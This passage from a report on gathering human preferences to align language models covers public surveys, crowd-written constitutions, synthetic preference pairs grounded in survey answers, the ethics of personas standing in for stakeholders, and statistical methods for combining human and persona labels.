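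In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, people chose between an ordinary Llama response and three hand-picked ones. Two of the hand-picked responses took opposite positions on a question of values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, and the third was balanced. In every country, people's choices spread widely in both directions.

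The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, almost all the answers favoured secular values over traditional ones, and self-expression over economic and physical security. They matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. People usually choose from four responses, and in sets of that size, a response with traditional values appeared for only 15 per cent of requests. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

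When the researchers changed the prompt to ask a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", a traditional response appeared for 60 per cent of requests. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

To test how this affects training, they took PRISM's questions and had GPT-4o mark whichever response better fitted a chosen value. When trained on ordinary responses, even from 21 different models, the model expressed that value better than the original only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on the varied responses did so 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o supplied all the labels, so the difference came from the responses. Personas would have the same problem, because even an accurate religious persona can't express its preference when both responses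 are secular.

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how people disagree about the same prompt. PRISM has only one person per prompt. Annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons, which helps show whether they preferred an answer for its argument or because it was shorter.

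Collecting these preferences is expensive. Annotators earned between \$28 and \$90 an hour, depending on country and education. If each comparison took two minutes, which is only a guess, their pay would total between \$218,000 and \$700,000. They also worked through a labelling platform, so they represent the public less well than the 15,000 people in the survey. Only 2,215 of the annotators were in groups that the researchers balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

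### Asking people for rules

A developer can also ask people how a model should behave in general. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did this with 1,002 American adults. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unusable ones.

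Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share of each group $g$ that agrees:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

A statement scores 0.57 if 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agree with it, and 0.64 if 80 per cent of both groups agree. The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85 per cent agreement in both groups. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 ideas, the same number as in the list of principles Anthropic already used for its Claude models.

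Under this rule, a small group can block a principle but can't add one that the larger group rejects. The rule keeps common ground and discards the disagreements that distributional pluralism is meant to preserve. The project also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, who probably include some of those who receive a machine-written letter without knowing it.

The researchers reworded each surviving statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model then applied these instructions to pairs of responses. Although the rules came from the public, the model's interpretation determined how they applied in each case, including when two rules conflicted.

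For comparison, the researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own principles. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more weight on objectivity and on adapting to people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Yet its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 points further from Americans' answers, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more frequent refusals to give an opinion. A model may therefore match public opinion less closely because it follows the public's wish for impartiality.

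OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used public input to find out where people disagreed with the company's existing Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had written three of the four responses to reflect different opinions, which avoids some of the sameness that Zhang and colleagues found.

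A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so it might have agreed with people almost as often without the Model Spec. This makes the 80 per cent figure an imperfect measure of support for the document.

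Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company uses the Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. The participants' answers can therefore affect a model, but only through wording that OpenAI's staff have approved.

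### Recording the reasons

A ranking doesn't show why someone preferred a response. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the roughly 15,000 criteria from OpenAI's study, which covered 986 requests. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own.

A response's score depends on which criteria it meets, and each criterion is weighted by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Participants could add their own criteria, but other participants never saw them, so each has only one rating. This puts ideas the researchers hadn't listed at a disadvantage, even if many people would have supported them.

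To test the scores, the researchers showed new responses to 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings of the responses to each request, the scores put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order as the combined ranking. As with personas, the scores predicted the group's preferences more accurately than an individual's.

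A shorter version keeps up to four popular criteria per request, all compatible with one another. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion against religious commentary and another in favor of relevant Islamic context, and the shorter version omits both. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

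*Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI, a method for connecting the two kinds of evidence. The method condenses people's preference labels, their reasons and their general statements about AI into a short list of candidate principles.

How researchers process ratings can also change the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of responses about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. People rated the same response differently in 85 per cent of cases, though this includes differences of only one point on a five-point scale. Men rated the responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did.

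After preparing the ratings in different ways, the researchers trained seven models on them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than using the majority's verdict, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22 per cent more than a yes-or-no one. Changing whose ratings the models learned from, for example liberals' instead of conservatives', moved the results by 3.4 to 5 percentage points. Ali and colleagues consider the effects of preparation stronger, but the two sets of figures use different units and aren't directly comparable. Two developers could ask the same people the same questions and still train noticeably different models if they prepared the answers differently.

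### Real answers, synthetic pairs

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) combines human and synthetic preference data and provides the closest comparison between them. It started from the Integrated Values Survey, which holds the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries. The survey's interviewers visit people in person and draw nationally representative samples, so it reaches many who would never join an online study. By comparison, PRISM had nine participants from India and one from Brazil.

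The researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education. Of the survey's 59 groups of questions, they kept the 41 that ask how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts and habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. Language models then turned the answers into preference pairs in two stages:

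1. A model reads a respondent's demographic details and their answers to one group of questions. It writes five realistic requests for advice, each with a short response that fits the answers and another that takes a plausible opposing position.
2. A model expands each short response into the kind of reply a chatbot would give, keeping its position.

Agarwal and colleagues put the total at about 500,000 pairs, although 2,000 people, 41 groups of questions and five requests make only 410,000.

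PLURAL therefore combines real answers with synthetic pairs. In Castricato and colleagues' dataset, GPT-4 had to guess what the 73-year-old woman thought about care homes. PLURAL records the respondent's general view, so the model only has to apply it to a case, though this still involves guesswork. In one pair, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred response advises against it. No respondent saw the request or either response, and someone who would normally never join an unofficial strike might make an exception for a dangerous factory.

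The conversion kept much of the information in the survey. A simple statistical model correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89 per cent of the time using the original answers and 78 per cent using the synthetic pairs, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The researchers also checked 50 pairs by hand and found that 98 per cent fitted the respondent's answers. Other details were sometimes wrong. For example, a model placed a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

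Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from the pairs by using DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared the results with GLOBE, an older study that scored societies from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored its answers on the same dimensions. They measured error as the average gap between the model's scores and the country's GLOBE scores.

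Training cut the error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the untrained model the user's country cut the error by at most 6.3 per cent, a reduction that could be due to chance. The gains from training were smaller with other starting models, at 6 to 7 per cent for two Qwen models trained for Brazil. GLOBE's scores come from middle managers, whose values may differ from those of the survey's respondents.

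For India, the researchers also tested how much the real answers contributed by running the same two stages on personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented people not based on survey answers.

| Training data | Error for India | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 pairs from PersonaHub personas | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| 5,000 pairs from survey answers | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| All the Indian survey pairs, about 18,000 | 0.943 | 27.7% |

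With the same number of pairs, real answers helped more than twice as much as invented personas. This is the best direct evidence that grounding improves preference data, but the two sets differed in other ways. The survey respondents were a balanced sample answering questions about values, while the personas were any that contained the text "india", which would include people from Indiana unless the researchers removed them. A cleaner test would compare the real answers of the same 100 Indian respondents with a model's guesses at those answers, using the same questions, so that any remaining advantage would have to come from the answers themselves.

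### PLURAL against human labels

Agarwal and colleagues also compared PLURAL with Community Alignment. They trained comparison models for India and Brazil on that dataset's human labels, then recruited 72 people from the two countries to judge pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote each one. The numbers below are the estimated chances that an evaluator would pick the PLURAL model's response.

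| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 | not tested | 0.57 |

PLURAL's overall lead over the human labels could be due to chance, though its lead in India was statistically significant. It used fewer pairs, about 18,000 for India compared with 54,000 from Community Alignment. PLURAL also required no new human labels, so even equal performance would be a good result.

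But the test suited PLURAL, because evaluators judged which response was more typical of values in their country. PLURAL's makers had designed it to capture such values, whereas Community Alignment's annotators had picked the responses they liked. The researchers also used only the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the result doesn't show how often people would notice a difference in ordinary use. Most of the evaluators were young men. Of the 68 Indians across both comparisons, 52 were under 30 and none was over 59.

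The evaluators also said which response fitted their own values, a judgment closer to what a preference label records. Agarwal and colleagues left those answers out of their analysis because they considered the sample too small to represent a country, so it is still unknown whether people would rather use the PLURAL model.

Training also removed most of the differences between countries. On GLOBE's dimensions, the real profiles of two countries differed by 0.494 points on average, but the models trained for them with DPO differed by only 0.089, or 18 per cent as much. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses instead kept 23 per cent of the variation after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two, so the preference pairs contained more variation than DPO preserved.

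If the models are that similar, much of the improvement can't be specific to each country. India's error fell by 0.36 points, to 0.94. Suppose another country's model differs from India's by the average 0.089 points. Its error for India would be at most about 1.03, still 0.27 points lower than the untrained model's. Training on another country's respondents would then have produced at least about three quarters of India's improvement. Agarwal and colleagues could check this by scoring each model against the other four countries. Until then, the falls in error are better evidence that PLURAL moves a model away from its default values than that it teaches the values of a particular country.

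### People and personas side by side

PLURAL's respondents answered in the survey's 2017–2022 round, before most people had used a chatbot. Their views on family or work may have changed little since then, but their views on what an AI should do have probably changed. Developers can detect such changes only by collecting new answers from people. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for the Anthropic Public Record, and plans to repeat the survey regularly. It covers attitudes to AI, so it can't replace preference labels, but developers could use it to see when old labels need checking. A persona panel's answers change when the developer switches to a newer model, whether or not public opinion has changed.

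A developer can survey the same people again, but many will not return. About a third of PRISM's participants returned after two years. Personas can be questioned as often as necessary, though only people can consent to take part.

| | Asking people | Using personas |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 58p in pay per rated message in PRISM. Zhang and colleagues paid \$28–90 an hour | Argyle and colleagues paid \$75 for 15,626 predictions. Profiles based on interviews cost far more |
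| Coverage | Only people whom the developer can reach and persuade to take part | Anyone the developer can describe, including people the model knows little about |
| Fidelity | A person's own judgement, limited by the responses on offer and influenced by style and flattery | Often right about which option a group prefers, much less reliable about individuals and about how opinion divides |
| New viewpoints | People can add ideas the developer missed, if the method lets them write as well as choose | Personas can suggest arguments, but the developer has to check that anyone holds them |
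| Repeatability | Slow, and some participants drop out | Fast, but results vary with the wording and the model |
| Change over time | New answers show how views have changed | Answers change with the model, and may miss changes among people |

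## Whether a simulated stakeholder can speak for a real one

Some critics would object to using personas in place of people even if a future model's personas always gave the same answers as their real counterparts, because inaccuracy is not their main complaint.

Suppose a benefits office is tuning an assistant for people who claim housing and disability payments. When a claimant has missed an appointment, the assistant can open with the penalty they may face or with how to get the absence excused. The office writes 500 claimant personas, has them choose between pairs of such replies, and trains the assistant on their choices without any claimant hearing about it. Suppose also that these choices are exactly the ones claimants would have made.

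The objection goes as follows:

1. Someone represents people in a decision only if those people have authorised them or can hold them to account.
2. The claimants did not authorise the personas and cannot hold them to account.
3. The persona labels therefore inform the office's decision, but they do not represent any claimant in it.

An exit poll does not elect anyone, even if it matches the result exactly. Similarly, the office can use the labels, but it cannot describe them as giving claimants a say.

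### Being predicted and having a say

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that explored replacing human participants with language models. Ten were favourable with few or no reservations, and only one was critical overall. Working faster or on a larger scale was a goal in 14 of them, and making data more diverse by simulating particular groups was a goal in eight.

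Agnew and colleagues think better models may eventually stop inventing facts and neglecting minority views, but they think simulating stakeholders would still conflict with the values of representation and inclusion. They cite the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's definition of representation as acting "in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to ...". For inclusion, they draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 work on public planning, which held that real participation has to give people some power.

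Perfect personas would nearly meet Pitkin's definition. An office that followed their labels would be doing what claimants wanted, and the labels would change whenever claimants changed their minds. The main objection to personas is therefore that they lack the power claimants have. Claimants at a meeting can refuse to answer, ask why the assistant mentions penalties, or take the story to a newspaper. A perfect persona might predict that claimants would walk out, but the office could ignore that prediction.

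Wang and colleagues connect misportrayal to an older argument in philosophy. Alcoff (1991) asked in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where carers and relatives may press for medical treatment while autistic people prefer accommodations and less stigma. They also mention researchers who blindfolded sighted people instead of working with blind people.

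A perfectly accurate persona would avoid most of these failures. But Wang and colleagues also cite Geddes's warning that when prediction costs little, letting people decide for themselves starts to look expensive. More accurate personas would make this problem worse, because the office's manager would find it harder to justify paying for a meeting with claimants.

Refusing to speak for others also has drawbacks. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Alcoff's paper, people who speak only for themselves may be abandoning a responsibility to speak out against oppression. An office that listened only to the claimants who turned up would overlook those too ill or frightened to come.

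### Representatives whom nobody appointed

In practice, someone can represent a group without being authorised by it or accountable to it. In *Writers Are Not Congressmen* (2025), the philosopher Wendy Salkin summarises her theory that a person becomes an informal representative when an audience treats them as speaking for a group. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives examples, including Greta Thunberg on climate change and the only Black person in a room, whom everyone else treats as speaking for all Black people.

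If the same theory covers personas, a persona begins to represent claimants as soon as managers cite its answers as what "claimants prefer". This hardly helps the office, because claimants then have a spokesperson they don't know about and can't dismiss.

Townsend and Lupin describe a less demanding way to gain authorisation, in which a person takes on the role and nobody in the group objects. The office could try something similar by publishing its profiles and labels and inviting claimants to dispute them. Silence would still be weak evidence of acceptance, and it would not be evidence if the claimants never saw the invitation.

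Defenders of personas can reply that human annotators also lack the authority to speak for others. If a labelling firm hires thirty former claimants, no other claimant has authorised them. Sharing a background with a group doesn't settle whether someone can speak for it either. *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* (Berkowitz, 2020) describes the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's unease when professional audiences ask him to speak for poor Black people. Táíwò, who is Black but belongs to an elite, thinks the practice does more to maintain elites than to change anything.

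In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) makes the answer depend on what the labels are for. Annotators may be extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, supplying evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercising authority over what the model does. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human feedback, to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. The public had no representation in that process, so replacing those annotators with personas would not have reduced it.

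Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no authority over a model, but a group might. Its members would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer would have to agree to let their decisions count even when it disagreed. This authority depends on who is judging, and a persona has no real person behind it. A perfect panel of personas could be used to predict exactly how such a group would vote, but the prediction would only be evidence of the group's decision and would not carry its authority.

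Applied to the benefits office, Coyne's scheme shows where this matters:

| Question about the assistant | What the answer depends on | What perfect personas could add |
|---|---|---|
| Has it given the right deadline for an appeal? | The regulations | Nothing |
| Do claimants find "failed to attend" insulting? | What claimants think | The answer |
| If a claimant mentions undeclared work, should it tell the fraud team? | A choice on which reasonable people disagree | A forecast of how claimants would vote |

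Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which designers keep control of a decision while appearing to have handed it to others. An office could easily do this with personas by writing the profiles, picking the replies and setting the weights, then telling an angry claimant that people like her chose the wording.

### People who cannot be asked

Some of the people with the most at stake are too young to authorise a representative. A toddler may lose her home if her mother misses a deadline, and a decision about housing support can affect children who are not yet born. If representation required consent, nobody could represent these children. But most people accept that a guardian can represent a child, partly because a court can remove a guardian who does it badly. Accountability to a third party must therefore help justify representing someone without their consent. An office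 that uses child personas could provide this accountability by naming an official who answers for what they say.

But the assumption of perfect prediction breaks down here. A toddler has no opinion about appointment letters for a persona to predict, so the persona has to work from a judgement about what is good for her. Political theorists call a representative who repeats people's expressed views a delegate, and one who judges their interests a trustee. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters and four older models. As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a yes or a no would serve the voter in the short and long run. In one version, the researchers combined the scores as

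$$U = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}},$$

and the trustee voted for whichever option had the higher total.

Suppose the benefits office uses this formula to decide whether a family should take an advance that it must repay from later payments. The model scores taking the advance at 80 in the short run and 40 in the long run, and refusing it at 20 and 60. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, taking the advance wins by 60 to 40. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, refusing wins by 52 to 48. The family's simulated vote therefore depends on the office's choice of $\alpha$ and on scores that a model made up.

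In the experiment, putting more weight on the long run moved votes towards the model's default, meaning how it voted without a voter profile. On contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a long-term trustee. Across the models, average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. Trustees also moved closer to expert opinion where experts largely agree, with support for limiting carbon emissions rising from 75 to nearly 100 per cent. The models' defaults matched the experts on those questions, so a shift towards the defaults could explain both results.

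Profiles of Republicans and people on low incomes changed most, which should worry a benefits office. A child persona is probably even more prone to such changes, because the child has expressed no views that would constrain the model.

### A representative that someone has accepted

An adult claimant could authorise a persona to represent them. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reads each bill and votes according to its owner's preferences. On a smaller scale, a claimant could agree to have a digital representative, and could then read its profile, correct its answers and switch it off. The claim that personas lack authorisation and accountability would be false in that case.

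In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues tested part of this idea with data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of three to five, participants wrote opinions on a political question. A model drafted a statement meant to win everyone's agreement, each participant criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other models to write a participant's criticism from the question, the draft, the participant's opinion and, optionally, other information about the participant.

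The study judged a representative by whether the person would be as satisfied with the final statement as if they had taken part, even if the representative didn't use their words. A model estimated how much each participant would agree with the statement. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when trained representatives stood in for participants, even when they replaced the whole group. Untrained models did significantly worse.

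Judging a representative by the group's final statement may miss its failures. When another model compared the final statements, replacing one person's criticism with a model-written one made about the same difference whichever model wrote it. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that the drafting model disregards unusual criticisms. If so, a representative that fails to raise a person's unusual objection could still pass the test, because the group's statement would have ignored the objection anyway. This may happen to a claimant whose disability makes phone calls impossible.

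The participants had consented to the study, but none of them checked what the models wrote on their behalf. Jarrett and colleagues say human endorsement would be the strongest test of a representative. They also intend their representatives for simulation, not as "substitutes for human accountability".

Someone who relies on a benefits office for the rent may not feel free to refuse a digital representative. One claimant's consent also doesn't cover another with a similar profile. Approval may also go out of date, so claimants would have to keep checking how they are represented. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) points out that once such agents interact with citizens or with one another, the information they take in can change how they represent people.

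### Adding to participation or replacing it

The office could use the same 500 personas in two ways. It could run them before a meeting with claimants, learn that mentioning a penalty first might frighten people out of replying, and put that concern on the agenda. Or it could adopt the wording the personas prefer and cancel the meeting. The prompts and labels might be identical, but in the first case claimants can still overturn the result.

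Neuman (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Justice After Identity*. Policymakers might use well-tested personas to anticipate objections and notice neglected arguments. But a government that owes a community a consultation can't meet that duty by asking a model what the community would say, because people have political standing as well as opinions. Neuman also wants the people affected to be able to correct a model's account of them and contest how much weight each view gets.

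Today's personas are better suited to finding objections than to showing who holds them. The simulated debates in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* produced many distinct arguments. But one test used 110 comparisons in which a survey showed one group of Koreans favouring a policy more than another, and the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. The benefits office should therefore raise the objection about penalties at the meeting without attributing it to any particular group of claimants.

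The case for letting personas replace people is strongest for decisions on which nobody would have consulted claimants anyway. An assistant may need thousands of judgements about wording, and few claimants would want to make them. If staff would otherwise guess, accurate personas would give claimants clearer replies without taking any power from them. This argument works for "failed to attend", but not for the question about the fraud team, because claimants have a strong interest in making that decision themselves, not just in having it predicted correctly.

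Agnew and colleagues would let participants help set the agenda, then supervise any substitutes and seek redress when the substitutes misrepresent them. They also accept that some people may want to give up their part in the process. A claimant might be happy to save time by leaving the wording to a model, but the office has to ask her first.

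## Dividing a labelling budget between people and personas

Some of the benefits office's claimants and the hospital's carers will agree to judge a few replies or letters, but hardly any will judge thousands. Persona labels are cheap enough for a developer to get one for every comparison. The developer then has to decide which comparisons people should judge, and how to use their answers to correct the persona labels on the rest.

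### Subtracting the personas' error

Suppose the hospital has profiles of 5,000 carers and uses a persona of each one to choose between the two discharge letters. It then asks 100 of the carers, picked at random, to choose for themselves. The simplest correction is to measure the personas' average error on those 100 and subtract it from the average of the personas' choices for all 5,000.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write this as

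$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)}_{\text{all the personas}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)}_{\text{their average error}}.$$

Here $f(X)$ is 1 if the persona with profile $X$ picks the one-page letter and 0 if it picks the three-page one, and $Y$ is the carer's own choice, coded the same way. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 carers chose one page but 90 of their personas did, so the personas overstated the share by 20 points. If 88 per cent of all 5,000 personas choose one page, the corrected estimate is 88 − 20 = 68 per cent.

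This estimate is right on average however bad the personas are, provided the 100 carers are a random sample. Bad personas only make it less precise. Its 95 per cent margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

With 5,000 personas the second term is tiny, so the margin of error depends almost entirely on $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$, which measures how much the personas' error varies from carer to carer. In the example, the personas are right for 74 carers, wrongly choose one page for 23 and wrongly choose three pages for 3, which gives a variance of 0.22. The variance of the carers' own answers is 0.21. The corrected estimate therefore has a margin of error of 9.2 points, compared with 9.0 from the 100 carers alone, so the hospital would have done slightly better without the personas.

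Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, give the exact condition for this. The plain correction does worse than people alone whenever the covariance between people's answers and the model's is less than half the variance of the model's answers. *PPI++* (2023) avoids the problem by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With the best weight, and plenty of personas, the variance of the estimate is usually

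$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)\,(1-\rho^2)}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and their personas'. The table applies both versions to the 100 carers. The last column imagines better personas, which match 85 carers, as many as repeated their own choice two weeks later.

| | Carers alone | Personas that match 74 carers | Personas that match 85 carers |
|---|---|---|---|
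| Margin with plain correction | 9.0 points | 9.2 points | 7.6 points |
| Margin with the best weight | 9.0 points | 8.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Number of carers the weighted estimate is worth | 100 | 109 | 164 |

The savings are modest even with personas that predict carers as well as carers predict themselves. At a correlation of about 0.2, which Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, 100 people plus personas would give an estimate as precise as 104 people alone. Flattening reduces the savings more than a constant bias does. If every persona rates a letter two points too high, subtraction removes the error. But if every persona gives the same answer, the correlation is zero and the personas save nothing, even if that answer is exactly the carers' average.

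Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the plain and weighted corrections on three American survey questions, with four small models and 100 human answers per question. For personas based on people's earlier answers, the average error was 51 per cent of the true value before correction, 9 per cent after plain correction and 5 per cent with the best weight. In terms of precision, the plain correction was equivalent to losing 36 of the 100 people, and the weighted correction to gaining seven.

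Correcting the overall average can worsen the estimate for a particular group. In Krsteski and colleagues' test on calorie intake, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they list but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. They also warn against using the same human answers to train the model and to correct it, because a model will look more accurate on answers it was trained on. When they divided 1,000 answers between the two uses, the final error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

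### Which questions need the most people

When a survey has several questions, the developer can also choose how much to rely on personas for each one, because they may be useful for only some. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested 68 questions with GPT-4o and 133 election questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best weight on the model's answers was zero for 26 of the GPT-4o questions and 40 of the Gemini questions.

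They propose dividing human answers among the questions by a square-root rule:

$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}.$$

$A_q$ is the variance left after the weighted correction, $w_q$ is the importance of the question, and $c_q$ is the cost of one answer. Suppose the hospital can afford 200 answers to two equally important questions, and the remaining variances are 0.16 and 0.04. The square roots are 0.4 and 0.2, so the first question gets 133 answers and the second 67. The total variance is then 10 per cent lower than with 100 answers each.

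The hospital doesn't know these variances before it asks anyone. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted them from the wording of each question, using a model trained on past surveys. Their full method reduced squared error by 11.4 per cent on one dataset and 10.5 per cent on the other, compared with asking equal numbers of people and using no model. Correction alone reduced it by 3.6 and 1.5 per cent. Some of the gain from reallocation could probably be had without a language model, since a rule from 1934 already puts more respondents where answers vary more.

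A developer with very few human answers can instead treat the model's estimate as a handful of extra respondents. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, show that if a model's estimate is as accurate as one from $r$ people, averaging it with the answers of $n$ people, weighted $r$ to $n$, gives an estimate as accurate as one from $n+r$ people. They tested sixteen models, thirteen of which stated percentages directly, and each matched the accuracy of between 6 and 23 people on older surveys. A panel of sixteen personas did not consistently do better than a stated percentage. Adding this many respondents helps a survey of 20 people substantially but barely improves one of 1,000.

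Spreading the budget across every question also gives better estimates than concentrating it on some of them. On recent American polls, the best model's predictions were as accurate as a survey of 31 people, and combining them with answers from 50 people on every question was as accurate as surveying 81. Bang and colleagues compared this with asking 100 people half the questions and giving the model those results to help it predict the rest. The estimates were then as accurate as surveying 131 people on the first half and 50 on the second, which gives the same average squared error as surveying 72 people on every question.

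A team that can't pay for new answers can still weight its personas to match a published survey, as Wang and colleagues do in *Prompts to Proxies*.

### Choosing the next comparison for a person to judge

These methods improve an estimate of how many carers prefer each letter, but they don't correct the training data. A preference pair needs the right label for each carer, and knowing that the personas choose one page 20 points too often doesn't show which carers they got wrong.

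*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a method for deciding which labels to replace. Each persona in WAPA represents a real person who can be asked, so the method doesn't apply to invented personas.

They start with a measure of how accurately the labels represent each person. For comparison $j$, a base model gives the probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that person $i$ prefers the first response. If the person's real choice $Y_{ij}$ is 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, the label's error is $(\hat p_{ij}-Y_{ij})^2$. A label of 0.9 has an error of 0.01 if the person picks the first response and 0.81 if they pick the second. A human label has no error. Over $M$ comparisons, the persona's supervision utility is

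$$U_i = 1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\ \text{not asked}} \mathbb{E}\big(\hat p_{ij}-Y_{ij}\big)^2.$$

The method then combines everyone's utilities into one measure of welfare:

$$J=\sum_i w_i\,h(U_i+\varepsilon),\qquad h(u)=\frac{u^{\rho}}{\rho}\quad(\text{or }\log u\text{ if }\rho=0).$$

The weight $w_i$ is a fixed priority, which the hospital might double for patients with little English. The curvature $\rho$, which is at most 1 and is not a correlation here, sets how much extra priority goes to people the labels represent badly. At $\rho=1$ they get no extra priority, and lower values give them more. The shift $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, and raising it weakens this extra priority. Unlike the rules for choosing among four letters, this function determines only who gets accurate labels, not whose preference wins.

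Nobody knows a label's error before asking the person, so WAPA estimates it from other models, called reference models. If their average probability for the first response is $\mu$, the expected error is

$$s=\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\mu)\hat p^2=(\hat p-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu).$$

This is large when the reference models disagree with the label, or when they are unsure themselves. The gain in welfare from asking the person is then approximately

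$$\frac{s}{M}\times w_i\times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

In one of their main settings, Ding and colleagues use a curvature of −5 and a shift of 0.5, so the last factor is $(U_i+0.5)^{-6}$. This is 0.335 ($1.2^{-6}$) for a persona at utility 0.7 and 0.133 ($1.4^{-6}$) for one at 0.9. The same expected correction therefore counts about 2.5 times as much for the first persona, so doubling the second persona's weight would not put it ahead.

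Suppose two carers have equal weights and ten comparisons each. The table shows the comparison with the largest expected error for each carer, leaving out the weights.

| | First carer | Second carer |
|---|---|---|
| Current supervision utility | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Persona label, as a probability of choosing one page | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average of the reference models | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected error $s$ | 0.33 | 0.49 |
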